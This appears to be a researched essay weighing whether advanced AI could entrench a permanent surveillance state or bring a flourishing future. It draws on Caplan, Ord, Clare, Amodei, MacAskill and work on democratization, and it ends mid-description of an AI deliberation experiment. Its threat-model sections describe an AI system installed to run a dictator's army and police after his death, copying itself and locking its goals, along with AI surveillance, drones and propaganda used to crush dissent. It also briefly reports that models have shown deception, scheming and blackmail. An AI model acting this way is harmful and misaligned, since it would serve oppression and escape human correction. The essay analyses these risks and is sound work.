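# Could advanced AI lead to a permanent Kafkaesque surveillance state or to a flourishing future?

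## What a surveillance state is and what "Kafkaesque" adds

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as understanding a letter or recognising a face, both of which are routine work for secret police. Some researchers and AI developers argue that AI could let one government watch everyone, put down every challenge and stay in power indefinitely, perhaps over the whole world. Others expect AI to make people healthier, richer and freer, and still others doubt that it can give rulers anything like that much control. They disagree partly because people use terms such as "surveillance state" and "Kafkaesque" loosely.

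### Autocracy, totalitarian rule and the surveillance state

An autocracy is a government in which one person or a small group holds power and the public has no effective way to remove them. Most autocracies are authoritarian. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reviews the political science and describes authoritarian rule as a system with little pluralism, little political competition and few checks on the executive. A classic case is Spain under General Franco, which the political scientist Juan Linz described in a 1964 study. Authoritarian rulers mainly want no opposition, so people who keep out of politics can often get on with work and family life.

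A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that demands the submission of the whole population in both public and private life. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and ranks global problems, lists mass violence, intrusive policing and a compulsory ideology among the usual marks. Its starkest example is the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population during their four years in power. Some historians of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union object that neither state ever came close to total control, and that both were much more chaotic than the word "totalitarian" suggests. That is a reason to define totalitarian rule by what a regime demands rather than by how much control it achieves, which depends on its means. AI might change those means. A totalitarian regime that lasted for many centuries, or forever, would be a case of stable totalitarianism, but none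 has yet come close to lasting that long.

A surveillance state is one that routinely monitors most of its population and uses the results to control behaviour. China is the most often cited example. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, reports that China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, a growing share of which use AI and face recognition.

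The constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin, in *The Constitution in the National Surveillance State* (2008), instead applies the term to any government that collects, collates and analyses information about populations in order to govern them. By that definition, the United States had become a surveillance state by the mid-1990s, and precursors date back at least to 1086, when William the Conqueror had his officials list the landholders of England for tax. Balkin points out that a modern state can hardly pay pensions or enforce laws against job discrimination without such records. He thinks the surveillance state is here to stay, but whether a country gets an authoritarian or a democratic one remains open. An authoritarian surveillance state collects all the information it can and keeps its own workings secret, while a democratic one collects what it needs, regularly deletes data, and lets the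 public see enough of its decisions to hold officials to account.

Privacy International is a campaign group, and its *Defining the surveillance state* is far more hostile. It describes a surveillance state as one that gathers information on everyone regardless of guilt, avoids judges and parliaments, and wrongly labels people as criminals while giving them little chance of redress. The group drew most of its material from Britain, a democracy.

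The narrower definition, which requires a state to monitor most people and to use the results to control them, falls between these. A pension office with a file on every citizen does not meet the second requirement. If the police start searching those files for people who went to a demonstration, the country has moved some way towards meeting it, even under the same elected government.

That movement can happen under different kinds of government. Sania and her co-authors compared six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain and a Chinese platform called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found that many of the features that help authoritarian practice appeared in both democracies and autocracies, in different mixtures, although they had expected sharp differences. These features included administrative data that ended up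 with the police, gaps in the rules against misuse, and users who ignored the human checks meant to catch mistakes. We can't infer how common this is from six cases, picked partly because enough public documents about them existed in English. But the cases do show that "surveillance state" names a method of governing that dictators don't necessarily use and elected governments may adopt.

### Collecting, interpreting, acting

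To control people through surveillance, a state has to collect data about them, interpret the data, and act on it. The essay from Schneier on Security describes a case in which all three steps happened within moments. Lao Duan, a Chinese citizen, was put on a blacklist after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he reached a major intersection on a visit to Beijing, a camera took his picture, software matched his face to his record, and a large electronic billboard nearby showed his face, name and citizen number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

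Collecting information used to be the expensive part of surveillance, because somebody had to follow a man to learn where he went and whom he met. Now his phone records his location, his bank card records his purchases, and his email provider has a record of his correspondents. Private firms do much of this collecting. In 1998 the American Civil Liberties Union counted 2,397 cameras trained on public places in Manhattan, and private owners ran all but 270 of them. Balkin notes that governments increasingly buy such information from companies. Because storage is cheap, an investigator can also look up what a person did last year, before anyone had a reason to suspect him.

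Interpretation proved harder to automate. In *AI and Spying*, Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people went and what they bought, from spying, which reveals what they said. Computers have long been able to search surveillance records. One of his examples is a search for every pair of phones that moved towards each other, were switched off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart, a pattern that suggests a secret meeting. But a telephone tap produces hours of talk, and until recently a person had to listen to it. Censors could filter messages for forbidden words, but people who knew which words were forbidden could use others.

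A rough calculation shows how tight this limit was. If a million people in a city each spend half an hour a day on the telephone, with two people on each call, they produce 250,000 hours of conversation daily. A listener working an eight-hour shift without a break can cover eight of those hours, so the police would need more than 31,000 listeners, about one for every 32 inhabitants. They would need still more people to write reports, compare them and listen to conversations in kitchens. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on a vast human network for this work. Other states chose whom to listen to, and everybody else had some privacy because there were too few listeners.

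A surveillance state also acts on what it learns. Sometimes this is already automatic, as when a speed camera triggers a fine. More often it takes police officers, judges, prison guards and clerks, who may be slow, corrupt or unwilling. The state can also act before any offence. Balkin observes that governments have moved from punishing wrongdoers towards predicting and blocking them, and his examples include the American watch lists that keep people off aeroplanes. A person whom an airline turns away because of a prediction has not been accused of any act that he could deny.

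### What AI can do in late 2026

AI's most direct effect here is to ease the shortage of people to listen. A language model is an AI system trained on text, and often on images and sound, that can read, summarise, infer and write. It can turn a recording of an hour-long meeting into a one-page summary. It can also sort millions of conversations by topic and identify who is discussing what, so the police can ask questions that no keyword filter could answer. Schneier's examples include who has talked about a certain subject in the past month, whether somebody told person A to do what he did, and who is planning to go to a protest. Other systems recognise faces in live video. AI now also works through agents, which are programs that break a goal into steps and carry them out using other software, alone or in large teams. An agent could in principle open a file on a person, look for his friends,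 read what they wrote, and draft the order to bring him in.

Like human analysts, all these systems miss important things and misread unimportant ones. The bigger difference is how easily a police force can add more of them. It has to recruit and train each new officer, but it can run as many copies of a program as its computers allow. Many of the more dramatic forecasts assume more capable systems, called powerful AI, that match or exceed top human experts in most intellectual work and can run as many copies at once.

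### Orwell's ruler and Kafka's court

Two novels supply most of the imagery for what life under such a system would be like, and they describe different troubles.

In George Orwell's *1984* (1949), the hero, Winston, has a telescreen in his home that receives and transmits at the same time. It picks up any sound above a very low whisper and anything that passes in front of it. Winston cannot know whether anyone is watching, so he has to behave as if someone always is. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the same principle to design a prison, the Panopticon, where the guards could see any prisoner at any time but no prisoner could tell when they were looking. Fear of being watched controls people even when nobody is watching, so fewer watchers are needed.

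Franz Kafka's *The Trial* (1925; translated by David Wyllie, 2005) begins with the arrest of a bank official, Josef K., on the morning of his thirtieth birthday. When he asks why, one of the policemen answers, "That's something we're not allowed to tell you." K. protests that he has never heard of the law they cite, and a policeman tells him that this is so much the worse for him. The policemen's supervisor does not know whether K. has been charged.

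Later K.'s lawyer explains how the court works. Neither the accused nor his counsel may see the court records or the indictment, so a written defence addresses the real charge only by luck. The court usually mislays or hardly reads the defence's first documents. Each official handles the part of a case that the law assigns to him, passes it on, and seldom learns the verdict or the reasons for it. The ranks above him are endless. A case may even move to courts that nobody can enter, where the lawyer loses touch with his own client. The novel has no tyrant to blame, and its officials work very hard, and some of them are kind.

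A system is Kafkaesque if it judges people by rules and evidence they cannot see, no one is accountable for its decisions, and there is no working appeal. This definition is stricter than everyday usage, which applies the word to any tedious bureaucracy. A secret police file does not make a system Kafkaesque if a judge can open the file and throw it out, and neither does a cruel law if people can read it and know which minister to hold responsible.

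Orwell's picture is frightening to the extent that the watchers see accurately, whereas Josef K.'s position in Kafka would be the same even if the court were entirely wrong about him. Better AI could therefore bring the world closer to *1984* by making fewer mistakes, without helping someone in K.'s place, who still could not find out the machine's findings or get anyone to reconsider them. Worse AI, widely used, might leave more people in that position. Balkin adds that much modern monitoring happens without the subject's knowledge and relies on inferences from innocent behaviour, unlike the Panopticon, where prisoners at least know about the tower. The legal scholar Daniel Solove had already argued in *Privacy and Power* (2001) that Kafka is the better guide to computer databases.

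A Kafkaesque surveillance state would watch nearly everyone, as in Orwell, and judge them by methods that even its own officials could not explain. It would be permanent if nobody, inside or outside it, could ever replace or reform it.

### The alternative, and where the forecasts part

A flourishing future is one in which people are healthy, secure, free to choose their lives and able to correct their institutions. All four conditions must hold. A population with superb medicine and no crime would still fall short if it had no way to remove a bad government, and so would a free people who were poor and ill. The ability to correct institutions is especially important here because any society will make serious mistakes with a technology this new, and the people harmed need a way to get those mistakes put right. A flourishing future can include some surveillance, since elections require voter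 registers and medical care requires patient records. Surveillance becomes dangerous when citizens can no longer see or stop what officials do with the records.

People who accept all these definitions can still expect opposite futures, because they give different answers to questions like these:

- What would it cost to have machines watch and understand everyone, and not only the people whom the police already suspect?
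- How often would the machines be wrong, either by flagging innocent people or by missing real opponents? A ruler who mainly wants people to be afraid may not care about the first kind of error. The second could finish him.
- Whose orders would the machines follow? Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse. If AI does their work, the power to refuse may disappear, or it may pass to whoever builds and runs the AI.
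- Could one regime reach the whole world, or would there always be rival states to compete with it and take in those who flee?
- How long could it last? A regime that hopes to go on for centuries has to survive the deaths of its leaders and a great many changes that none of them foresaw.
- Will laws, courts, companies and privacy tools restrain governments in time, given that governments write the laws and are often the companies' customers?

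## The case that AI could make a surveillance state permanent

Every totalitarian regime so far has fallen, softened or lasted less than a century. People who fear a permanent one accept that record. They argue that such regimes ended for only a few reasons, and that AI could remove all of them. Laid out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Totalitarian regimes will keep appearing. For this, the coming century only has to resemble the last one.
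2. Past regimes ended because foreign armies defeated them, because their own people resisted, or because new leaders lost faith in the system. This list has to be complete, since a regime that dealt with these causes could still die of another.
3. Powerful AI could remove all of these causes. It would have to do much of the work of soldiers, police and officials, and stay loyal while doing it.
4. Some ruler will get such AI and use it this way before anyone can stop him. He would need both the wish and a long enough lead over his rivals.
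5. Nothing else would then bring the regime down. This has to hold for centuries, against events that nobody has foreseen.

A surveillance state would be permanent only if all five conditions hold. If only some hold, the result could still be terrible, such as a police state that lasts for several generations.

### Succession and the outside world

Much of the historical part of the argument comes from "The totalitarian threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan rejects the idea that totalitarian systems collapse because they do not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The Nazis lost power only through military defeat. Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life if he had followed the less aggressive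 foreign policy his generals preferred.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life, but neither secured a successor as ruthless as himself. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let some of the regime's critics publish. Deng Xiaoping effectively returned farming to private hands. Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan argues that these leaders changed course mainly because they could compare their own country with freer ones, where people were visibly richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves.

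A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can no longer borrow ideas and may fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. The dilemma would disappear under a single world government, because its people would have no freer country to envy and it would have no rival to keep up with. It would also ease if a few totalitarian states divided the world among them, since each would need to keep pace only with other stagnant societies.

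Caplan agrees that better surveillance would make dissent easier to root out, but he doubts that it would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because they were already stable as long as their leaders believed in them. After Stalin's death, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to such regimes was a secret sceptic inside the party who said the right things until he was in charge. Technology would therefore do most to prolong such regimes if it could identify these sceptics or make them irrelevant. Caplan suggests that brain scans, drugs that make people docile, genetic screening for obedience, and medicine that keeps the same dictator alive indefinitely could do this. He also thought it highly implausible that the first country to make an AI breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to subdue the others.

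If Caplan is right, using cameras and language models only to watch the public will not make a regime permanent. AI would also have to solve the problem of succession, and its first owner would have to stay ahead. The historical evidence for this is thin, though. Caplan says the falls of the Soviet bloc's communist governments were so closely connected that they count as roughly one observation.

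### What would count as permanent

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) writes that humanity could lose its long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or permanent oppression. He calls the last of these an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. The familiar kind is an enforced dystopia, like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

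Ord regards Hitler's and Stalin's empires as proof that a regime can grow very large while keeping extreme control over its citizens. He finds it unclear whether either man aimed to rule the whole world or had the means to make his rule last. AI could help a regime last by allowing detailed, automated monitoring of public places, physical and online. But the internet and encrypted messages help rebels. Ord accepts that the overall effect of these technologies might favour freedom, and claims only a credible chance that it will favour control.

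By his test, a dystopia counts as permanent if entering it closed off almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if the regime itself eventually ends. If those chances are still open when it falls, it was a dark age, however long it lasted. A tyranny that ruled for five centuries but left people able to rebuild a free society would be a dark age, while a shorter one that left a ruined planet might count as permanent. The definition of stable totalitarianism as rule that lasts for many centuries is easier to apply, but it measures something slightly different.

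Ord thinks other disasters are much more likely than an enforced dystopia. *Critical review of The Precipice* reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. AI escaping human control accounts for about ten percentage points of that and engineered pandemics for three, which leaves less than four points for everything else, including enforced dystopia.

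### Emergence, domination, entrenchment

Stephen Clare divides these worries into three steps in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024). A totalitarian regime has to emerge, come to dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely.

The first step, the rise of a totalitarian regime, is the easiest to believe. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half the world's countries as autocracies. Few of them are totalitarian, but many could become so.

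Domination is harder. The Mongols controlled about 30% of the world's people and the British Empire about 25%. In the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under communist governments, though not under a single ruler. Clare describes two ways to go further. A state with much better AI than its rivals could dominate them by defeating them or just by threatening to. Or a totalitarian movement could take over a government that was already powerful, as the Nazis did in Germany, or an international body that states had set up to manage a global danger.

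To entrench itself, the regime would have to overcome all the forces that ended earlier ones. It could use surveillance to watch for rivals developing dangerous technology, at home or abroad, and to find resistance movements while they were still small. Clare suggests that a dictator could solve the succession problem by putting an AI system in charge of the army, the police and the computer networks, and ordering it to pursue his aims after his death. The system could make many copies of itself, move to new hardware as the old wore out, and use error-correcting software to keep its goals from changing.

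This is the most direct answer to Caplan. An AI successor would not grow old or begin to doubt the party after a visit abroad. But the dictator would have to trust it completely, and current systems give him little reason to. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and shares the fear of AI-backed tyranny, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI models are unpredictable and hard to control, and have already shown deception, scheming and blackmail. A ruler who could not be sure of his own deputies would be handing his army to something he understood even less. The argument for a permanent regime depends heavily on whether engineers could keep software serving one purpose for centuries.

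### Four tools that reinforce each other

Amodei gives a detailed account of what a ruler could do while still alive. He imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies that work ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Once an autocrat had it, the reluctance of his soldiers and police to commit cruelties would no longer restrain him. Amodei is most worried about four uses:

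- Autonomous weapons. A swarm of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army, and could also suppress dissent by following every citizen around.
- Surveillance. AI could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic communications and make sense of them. It might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
- Propaganda. An AI agent that got to know someone over years could use that knowledge to shape all of his opinions.
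- Strategy. AI advisers could plan diplomacy, war and research for a ruler. Amodei calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who united Germany in the nineteenth century.

He says outright that the strategic adviser would make the other tools more effective. An example shows how those tools could also strengthen one another. Suppose a dozen army officers plan a coup. Surveillance picks up their conversations, so the ruler knows whom to send drones after. The drones can seize the plotters without the help of other officers, some of whom may sympathise. Without drones, the ruler would have to give the list of plotters to policemen who might be involved. Propaganda has already made it harder for the plotters to find recruits, and the surveillance records show which message is likely to work on each person they approach. The adviser works out whether to arrest the group now or wait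 to see who else joins.

The evidence for some of these tools is much better than for others. Surveillance is the closest to existing practice, because language models can already sort and summarise conversations in bulk. Breaking into computers has also become more plausible. In a later post, Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that leading AI systems pose real risks to cybersecurity, although this does not show that they could break into any computer in the world. Drones are already important in the war in Ukraine, but Amodei notes that they are not yet fully autonomous. The evidence is weakest for propaganda. Amodei points to "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" as signs of how strongly chatbots can affect people. Those cases involve only some users, many of whom sought out the chatbot's company, so they tell us little about whether a hated government could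 win over most of its population.

The claim about silent dissenters is also doubtful, because it requires AI to infer what people think from what they do and to be right about the few who matter. Critics who stress prediction errors dispute that AI can do this.

Amodei considers several objections to his argument. Nuclear weapons might deter a conqueror, but he fears that powerful AI could locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might also never create an obvious moment to retaliate. He thinks countries could defend themselves with their own drones and cyberdefences only if their AI were about as good as the attacker's. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader's advantage may keep growing.

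He and Caplan disagree about how long the first country to build powerful AI would keep its lead, which neither can yet establish. If rivals catch up within a year or two, world conquest looks much less likely. Amodei warns that people could still end up living under several AI-backed autocracies, each too strong for its own citizens to overthrow. By Caplan's reasoning, even one free and prosperous country among them would make the autocracies' officials less sure of their system. That pressure would weaken if AI had replaced most of the officials.

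Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might do this, because China combines strong AI, autocratic government and an existing system of high-tech surveillance. He puts democracies with leading AI second. Their safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on the public partly depend on how many people would have to cooperate, and AI tools need few operators. He then lists undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and finally AI companies, including by implication his own. Ranking China first suits Anthropic commercially, since Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and supports supplying AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, but telling the public to watch AI companies closely suits the company much less.

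He does not say how likely any of this is. He assumes that powerful AI is quite likely to arrive within a few years, but admits that progress may be slower and that some or all of the dangers may never arise.

### Putting numbers on it

Clare does offer a number. For roughly the next century, he makes three guesses and multiplies them:

| What has to happen | Clare's guess |
|---|---|
| Future technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment technically possible | 25% |
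| A leader or group tries to use it to entrench their rule | 25% |
| They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed | 5% |
| All of the above | about 0.3% |

The product is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125, which Clare rounds to 0.3%, or about 1 in 330.

The low total depends mostly on the guess that an attempt would have only a 5% chance of success. Even if the technology were certain to work and somebody were certain to try, the total would reach only 5%. Doubling any of the guesses doubles the total, but each 25% could at most quadruple, while the 5% could grow twentyfold.

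Clare supports that belief with general reasons. A would-be eternal dictator would have to solve hard technical problems, overcome fierce resistance and head off countless social changes, and nobody has come close before. These are good reasons to put the probability below 50%, but not to choose 5% over 1% or 20%. Clare says that the true figure could be much higher or lower. He also says that his estimate is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to fight back. It would therefore be too low if people took it as a reason to relax.

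The 25% chance that anyone tries looks low. Clare himself mentions Chinese emperors who experimented with elixirs of immortality, and Kim Il-Sung of North Korea, who spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people. If ninety autocracies each independently had a 1% chance of making the attempt during the century, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Only a few of them may ever have good enough AI, which would lower the figure, though Clare notes that a regime could buy, copy or steal technology it had not invented.

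Modest disagreements like these change the answer enormously. Someone who chose 50%, 50% and 25% would get about 6%, or 1 in 16, while someone who chose 10%, 10% and 1% would get 1 in 10,000. The calculation helps show where two people disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

Caplan's estimate is much higher, mostly because he allows ten times as long for a totalitarian world government to begin. In his 2008 chapter he gives a 5% chance that one will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century, close to Clare's 0.3%. Caplan would presumably put the next hundred years below that average, since he expects world government to emerge only over several centuries, if at all.

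The similar numbers rest on quite different reasoning. Caplan's estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality changes his estimate much less, to 3% if parents are free to choose and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. So his 5% is mostly a forecast about political union, and it implies at most about a one-in-five chance of a single world state. It gives no independent support to the claim that AI will make tyranny permanent, although people who make that claim often cite it.

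An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours page called Caplan's 5% estimate much too high because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be permanent. That objection is partly mistaken, since his estimate required a regime to last only a thousand years.

Clare's estimate may also be too low. He expects other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower because it would be bad for all of them, but autocracies often help each other. Germany, Italy and Japan were allies in the Second World War, and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea cooperate loosely today. Rulers with a fanatical creed might also refuse to let AI change their minds, and might use it to stop anyone else from questioning the creed.

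Most importantly, a regime could do immense and lasting harm without ruling the world. Clare says that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by taking over one great power and ruling it permanently. Yet his calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which seems to exclude a regime content to keep what it has. Autocracies produce perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the world's output. If they kept that share and never reformed, hundreds of millions of people could live under permanent oppression while other countries stayed free. This must be at least as likely as a permanent world regime, and could be several times more likely because it requires no conquest.

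## The case that AI leads to a freer and richer world

Amodei, who warns of AI-backed tyranny, also wrote the most detailed forecast of a good outcome. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, more than a year before that warning, describes what the world could look like five to ten years after powerful AI arrives if everything goes right. He calls his predictions guesses. He runs a company that sells AI, and he admits that hopeful talk from such companies can look like propaganda.

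### A century of medicine in a decade

Amodei first asks how far extra intelligence helps with a given problem. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a cleverer scientist may still have to wait days for cells to grow. Particle physicists lack data more than ideas. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, laws and habits slow down change, and nobody can break the laws of physics. For these reasons he rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in a few days.

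In biology, though, he thinks talent is scarce. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that comes from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about the system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit almost any gene. If cleverer people would have realised this sooner, millions of AI biologists, designing experiments and directing laboratory robots, might find such tools ten times as fast. Ten years at that rate would bring a hundred years of progress. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit that much progress into one year, because many experiments can't start until earlier ones have produced results.

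He therefore predicts that doctors will be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years.

CRISPR is a favourable example because the raw material had been available for decades, so it is weak evidence about discoveries that still require better instruments or longer experiments. The lifespan forecast is even weaker. Amodei notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century and that another doubling would continue the trend. But he also says that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, while the next would require drugs that slow ageing. Researchers could not confirm within ten years that people would live to 150.

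He is less confident about poverty, because intelligence can't solve corruption and weak institutions as readily as it can scientific problems. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level of roughly $13,000 in five to ten years. Even if the 20% is growth per person, income would reach only about $5,000 after five years, and it would take the full ten to get close to China's level, at about $12,400. The fastest-growing East Asian economies managed about 10% a year in the late twentieth century.

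### What AI has delivered so far

If Amodei is right about what holds science back, AI should advance fastest in fields that need no laboratories or patients, such as mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, according to The Decoder.

Medicine is moving more slowly. The most advanced success so far is probably zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, which BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes as designed with AI. The Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion. In two large trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026), 33% and 25% of patients on the drug had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1% on a placebo. It then beat a rival pill that works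 on the same protein, by 35% to 14%. The American drug regulator is giving it a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Those trials are good evidence that the pill works, but they don't show how much AI contributed to finding it, or whether chemists would have found something similar without it. Judging that would require the success rates of many drugs, and few AI-found drugs have reached trials. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that they tend to do better than others in the first phase of testing, which mainly checks safety, but that this advantage may not last into later phases. A drug that Verge Genomics found with AI for the nerve disease ALS failed in an early trial. Insilico Medicine gave the first patient its AI-found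 drug for lung scarring in a late-stage trial in September 2026, and the company's announcement says approval is expected to take three to four years if all goes well. None of this rules out a century of progress in a decade, since Amodei counts the decade from when powerful AI exists. But it suggests that waiting for patients' bodies to respond will take up a large part of that decade.

### Life after scarcity

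Amodei thinks that in a world where AI has cured most diseases and does most of the work, how people earn a living is a harder question than how they find meaning. At first, he argues, when AI can do 90% of a job, the worker will become more productive at the remaining 10%. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that this no longer holds, and society will need a new way to share wealth. A universal basic income may be a small part of it, but he thinks nobody has yet described the rest well. He worries less about meaning, since most people already enjoy activities that someone else does better.

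In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) takes that worry much further. He assumes that people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safely and govern it well, and that problems such as scarcity and sickness are gone. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with most earlier utopias, which still had those problems but handled them more fairly. People in Bostrom's world could learn to live well without paid work, as some aristocrats did. The deeper difficulty is that effort outside work would also lose its practical point, a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumentality". Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and a parent might know that a machine would bring up the child better.

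The book offers no evidence that such a world is coming, and its argument doesn't require any. It is relevant here because good government is one of its assumptions. People who no longer have to work, and whose work nobody needs, can live freely only if whoever controls the machines lets them.

In *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses arithmetic to consider what to aim for. He separates the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, which he calls Surviving, from the value of the future if it does, which he calls Flourishing. He measures Flourishing as a share of the value of the best future people could feasibly reach.

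His illustrative numbers, which are close to his own views, are an 80% chance of surviving and a future worth 10% of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best possible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would instead give an 80% chance of gaining the missing 90%, and 0.8 × 0.9 is 72%. The second gain is 36 times the first. With S for the chance of survival and F for the value of the future after it, the ratio is

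S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S).

At 95% and 5% it rises to 361, and at 99% and 1% to 9,801.

These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody is about to do. The gap is much narrower for small improvements. At MacAskill's starting point, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.1% of the best possible value, and one more point of flourishing adds 0.8%. Work on survival would therefore be the better choice if a point of survival were more than eight times as easy to gain as a point of flourishing. MacAskill calls the difficulty of making progress on flourishing the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. His 10% estimate for flourishing is also a moral judgement that no one can check. Someone who put it at 50% would get a ratio of 4 rather than 36.

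MacAskill treats the concentration of power in a few people's hands, a danger central to the fear of a permanent surveillance state, as a problem of flourishing. In his view, a world could survive, cure its diseases and still lose most of its possible value because a small group fixed its course. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state of society in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can thrive, major decisions follow careful thought and many futures remain open. A rich autocracy could have a very low risk of catastrophe but meet none of the other conditions. He prefers viatopia to committing to a detailed utopia because people know too little about what the best utopia would be.

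### Does wealth bring freedom?

Amodei believes that AI by its nature will tend to improve health and reduce poverty. He sees no strong reason to believe that it will also tend to advance democracy and peace, since AI helps both sides in a conflict and seems likely to give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. But he expects healthier, better educated and happier people to favour democracy, all else being equal. He argues that people want to express themselves once their other needs are met, and that authoritarian rulers thrive on fear and resentment.

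Political scientists have tested for decades whether economic growth leads to democracy. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset pointed out in 1959 that rich countries were more often democracies than poor ones. That could be because growth turns dictatorships into democracies, or because democracies last longer once they are rich. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), followed countries from 1950 to 1990 and found that growth did little to make dictatorships democratic, but that rich democracies almost never collapsed. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes, in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003), replied that this period was too short, and that growth did help create democracies in data going back to the nineteenth century. Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, in *Income and Democracy* (2008), then compared countries with their own past instead of with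 one another. The link between income and democracy disappeared, which suggests that something else in a country's history had produced both.

Wealth seems to protect free institutions better than it creates them. Amodei concedes that the trend from development to democracy is "very loose", and notes that American policymakers wrongly expected trade to liberalise China as it grew richer. Singapore rose from poverty to become one of the world's richest countries under a single party that has governed since 1959. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are rich monarchies whose rulers never had to win a competitive national election.

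The Gulf monarchies may be a better comparison for an economy that runs on AI. Oil and gas bring in a lot of money with few workers, so rulers can pay their citizens instead of taxing them and have less reason to bargain with them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) fears something similar on a much larger scale. He argues that after the industrial revolution, governments built public schools, pensions and health care partly to head off socialist revolution, at a time when owners and armies needed many healthy, skilled people. If AI and robots can do the work and the fighting, their owners lose that reason to share. They might then undo public education and would have no incentive to pay for a basic income.

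Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme and accepts that AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. His argument also has a gap, because voters in a working democracy can tax the owners of machines whether or not the owners need those voters. Still, his argument gives a reason to doubt that even the weak historical link between wealth and freedom would hold in a world with advanced AI. Countries have usually grown rich through the work of their people, who could strike, but in Amodei's best case they would grow rich without that work.

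### Helping citizens to agree

AI might also strengthen democracy directly, by improving how people argue and decide. Amodei suggests it could help courts apply the law impartially, help people claim the public services they are entitled to, and find common ground among citizens. Researchers have tested the last idea in experiments.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and tested on 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and showed the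 group the winning drafts. The members ranked these drafts, criticised the winner in private and received a revised version.

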